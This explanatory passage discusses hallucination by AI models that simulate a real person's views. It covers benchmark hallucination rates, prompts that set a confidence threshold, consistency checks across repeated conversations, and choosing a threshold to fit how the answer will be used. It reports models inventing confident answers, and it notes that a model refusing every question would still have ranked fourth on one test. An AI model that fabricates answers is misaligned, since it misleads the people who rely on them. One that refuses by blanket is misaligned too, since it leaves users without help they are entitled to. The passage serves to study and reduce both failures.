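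Training by the developer seems to make a large difference. The hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis found that the newer model was no less accurate. Incentives may also be changing. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis now gives separate credit for a low hallucination rate in its main ranking of models, although this counts for only 5% of the total and accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%.

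Kalai and colleagues suggest a more precise instruction, which states how confident the model must be and the penalty for a mistake. They propose it for tests, but it can be adapted to a simulated person. A user might write: "Answer as the commissioner only if you are at least 75% confident that her record supports the answer. Otherwise leave the role and say what is missing." Asking what is missing helps because an invented answer often hides a partial one that the record does support. For example, the record may show that the commissioner likes cycling and dislikes spending on pilot schemes, even if it doesn't settle what she thinks of cargo bikes.

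Asking a model the same question several times can reveal that its answer is a guess. Kalai and colleagues mention research that detects hallucinations by looking for inconsistent answers, and DeepSeek's three different answers about one person's birthday are a simple example. If a simulated commissioner favours cargo bikes in 11 of 20 new conversations and opposes them in 9, the model has no stable prediction. Consistent answers are weaker evidence of whether the model is guessing, because a model with information only about her party may give the party's view all 20 times.

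Models can also abstain too much. A model that refused to answer every question would be useless, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models when the test came out in November 2025.

The right confidence threshold depends on what the user will do with the answer. A debater preparing for an opponent may want every objection the model can produce, including those with a 10% chance of coming up, because preparing for an unused objection wastes only a few minutes. Someone writing a briefing on what the opponent will decide might ask for 75% or 90%. A sentence that begins "she said" needs a record of her saying it, however confident the model is.
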